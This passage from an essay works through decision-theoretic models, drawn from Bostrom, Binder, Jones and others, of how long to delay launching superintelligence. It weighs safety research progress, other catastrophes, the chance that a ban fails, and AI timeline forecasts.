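This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

At a risk just below 97%, launching would probably kill everyone, and it would raise the average lifespan only because of a small chance of extremely long lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

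A more realistic version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

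| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only when the starting risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it is very slow, too many of them die before it helps.

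The 30-year wait in the earlier example cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, which means reducing it by about 4.5% a year, or 0.9 percentage points in the first year. But about 2.5% of people would die in that year, and a launch at 20% risk would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so their deaths would lower the average person's chance of being saved by about 2 percentage points. Under the formula, it is therefore better to launch immediately. Even if the ban were certain to last, waiting 30 years would cut people's average remaining life from 1,120 years to about 650, because more than half of them would die before the launch.

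These results depend heavily on how people value the future. With a starting risk of 80% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 14.3 years. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises to 75.8 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it falls to 27.1 years. Adding the assumption that extra years are worth less to people who already have many raises it to 31.7 years. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's general approach and still support a long ban.

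Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because researchers can then study it directly and use its help. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. A ban that starts now would do nearly the opposite, though it would avoid the danger of stopping too late.

In another version of the model, developers test the system as they make it safer and launch it when the results are good enough. This does better on average than fixing a launch date in advance, and it resembles a conditional ban. But the tests are weak. A system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a few passes do little to distinguish them.

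Medical progress could make a longer wait worthwhile. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then lead to fewer deaths than a 10-year wait would without that progress. Supporters of a long ban therefore have a strong reason to protect medical research, including research that uses permitted AI.

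Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and includes Bostrom's paper among them. Bostrom doesn't claim that his models justify any particular policy, and the models leave out everyone who hasn't been born yet.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If their lives count as much as those of people alive now, a delay of a few decades matters very little compared with even a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom made this argument in 2003 and found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human survival more likely.

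In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that build up during the wait. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as other catastrophes would lower the chance of surviving until the launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking, and warned that selfish decision-makers would accept more risk.

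Suppose other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 4.5% a year, the best time to launch it is after about 49 years, when the risk is down to about 2%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best time under Bostrom's formula is immediately, and the difference comes entirely from whose lives each calculation counts.

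Bostrom summarises a related 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

To see why, suppose as a simplification that life at today's income is worth 6 units and each tenfold rise in income adds 2.3. A tenfold rise would then justify a risk of up to 28%, and a hundredfold rise up to 43%. If extra income lost value so quickly that a tenfold rise added only 0.9 units and a hundredfold rise 0.99, the acceptable risk would be about 13% for the tenfold rise and 14% for the hundredfold rise, so growth beyond tenfold would justify almost no additional risk. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces deaths, because extra years of life lose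 value more slowly than extra income does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model gives a reason to worry about slow growth. It describes a period when humanity is rich enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can shorten this period and make long-run survival more likely, even if it raises the risk at first. This is a good argument against a ban that would make the world much poorer, but a weaker one against a ban on superintelligence alone, because countries could keep getting richer in other ways and spend some of that wealth on safety.

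### When another year stops paying

The chance that a ban fails can be added to Binder's approach. Let p be the risk of launching superintelligence at a given moment, and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let h be the yearly chance of some other catastrophe, and f the yearly chance that the ban fails. If survival is all that matters, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

r × p > h × (1 − p) + f × (p2 − p)

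The left side is how much safer a launch becomes in a year. The right side is what people lose by waiting, through other catastrophes and the extra danger if the ban fails. As p falls, each year of research removes less risk, while a failed ban becomes worse compared with a planned launch.

The table again starts with a 20% risk that falls by 4.5% a year, and uses a 0.1% yearly chance of another catastrophe.

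| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Risk if it fails (p2) | Best length of wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Makes no difference | About 49 years |
| 0.5% | 40% | About 27 years |
| 2% | 20% | About 21 years |
| 2% | 40% | About 9 years |

In the last row, waiting nine years gives about an 82% chance of a good outcome, compared with 80% for launching now and 77% for waiting 30 years. A fragile ban can therefore be worth having for a while even if waiting for enhanced people would be a mistake.

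The rule works best for alignment research that makes steady progress. Enhancement might contribute almost nothing for 35 years and then help a great deal, so the gain in any one early year would look too small to justify waiting. People considering enhancement should instead compare the whole wait with the alternatives, and do so again if the expected date slips, because years already spent waiting are no reason to wait longer.

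### If superintelligence is only a few years away

A common objection to enhancement is that it will come far too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

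Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent a runaway acceleration afterwards. The shortage might add some years, but it would not add the two decades that even a child conceived today would need to become a researcher.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human enhancement can't outpace AI development. Their supplement, *If Anyone Builds It*, describes enhancement as "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They want governments to stop the AI companies first.

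That answers the objection, but it makes the value of enhancement depend almost entirely on getting a ban. If there were a 10% chance of a ban long enough for enhancement to matter, a programme that would cut the risk by 15 percentage points under such a ban would cut the expected risk today by only 1.5 points. That could still justify a research budget, since the work is so slow that starting it only after a ban would add years to the wait. But people who expect superintelligence soon have a strong reason to put most of their effort into securing the ban. Lifland and colleagues likewise call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.
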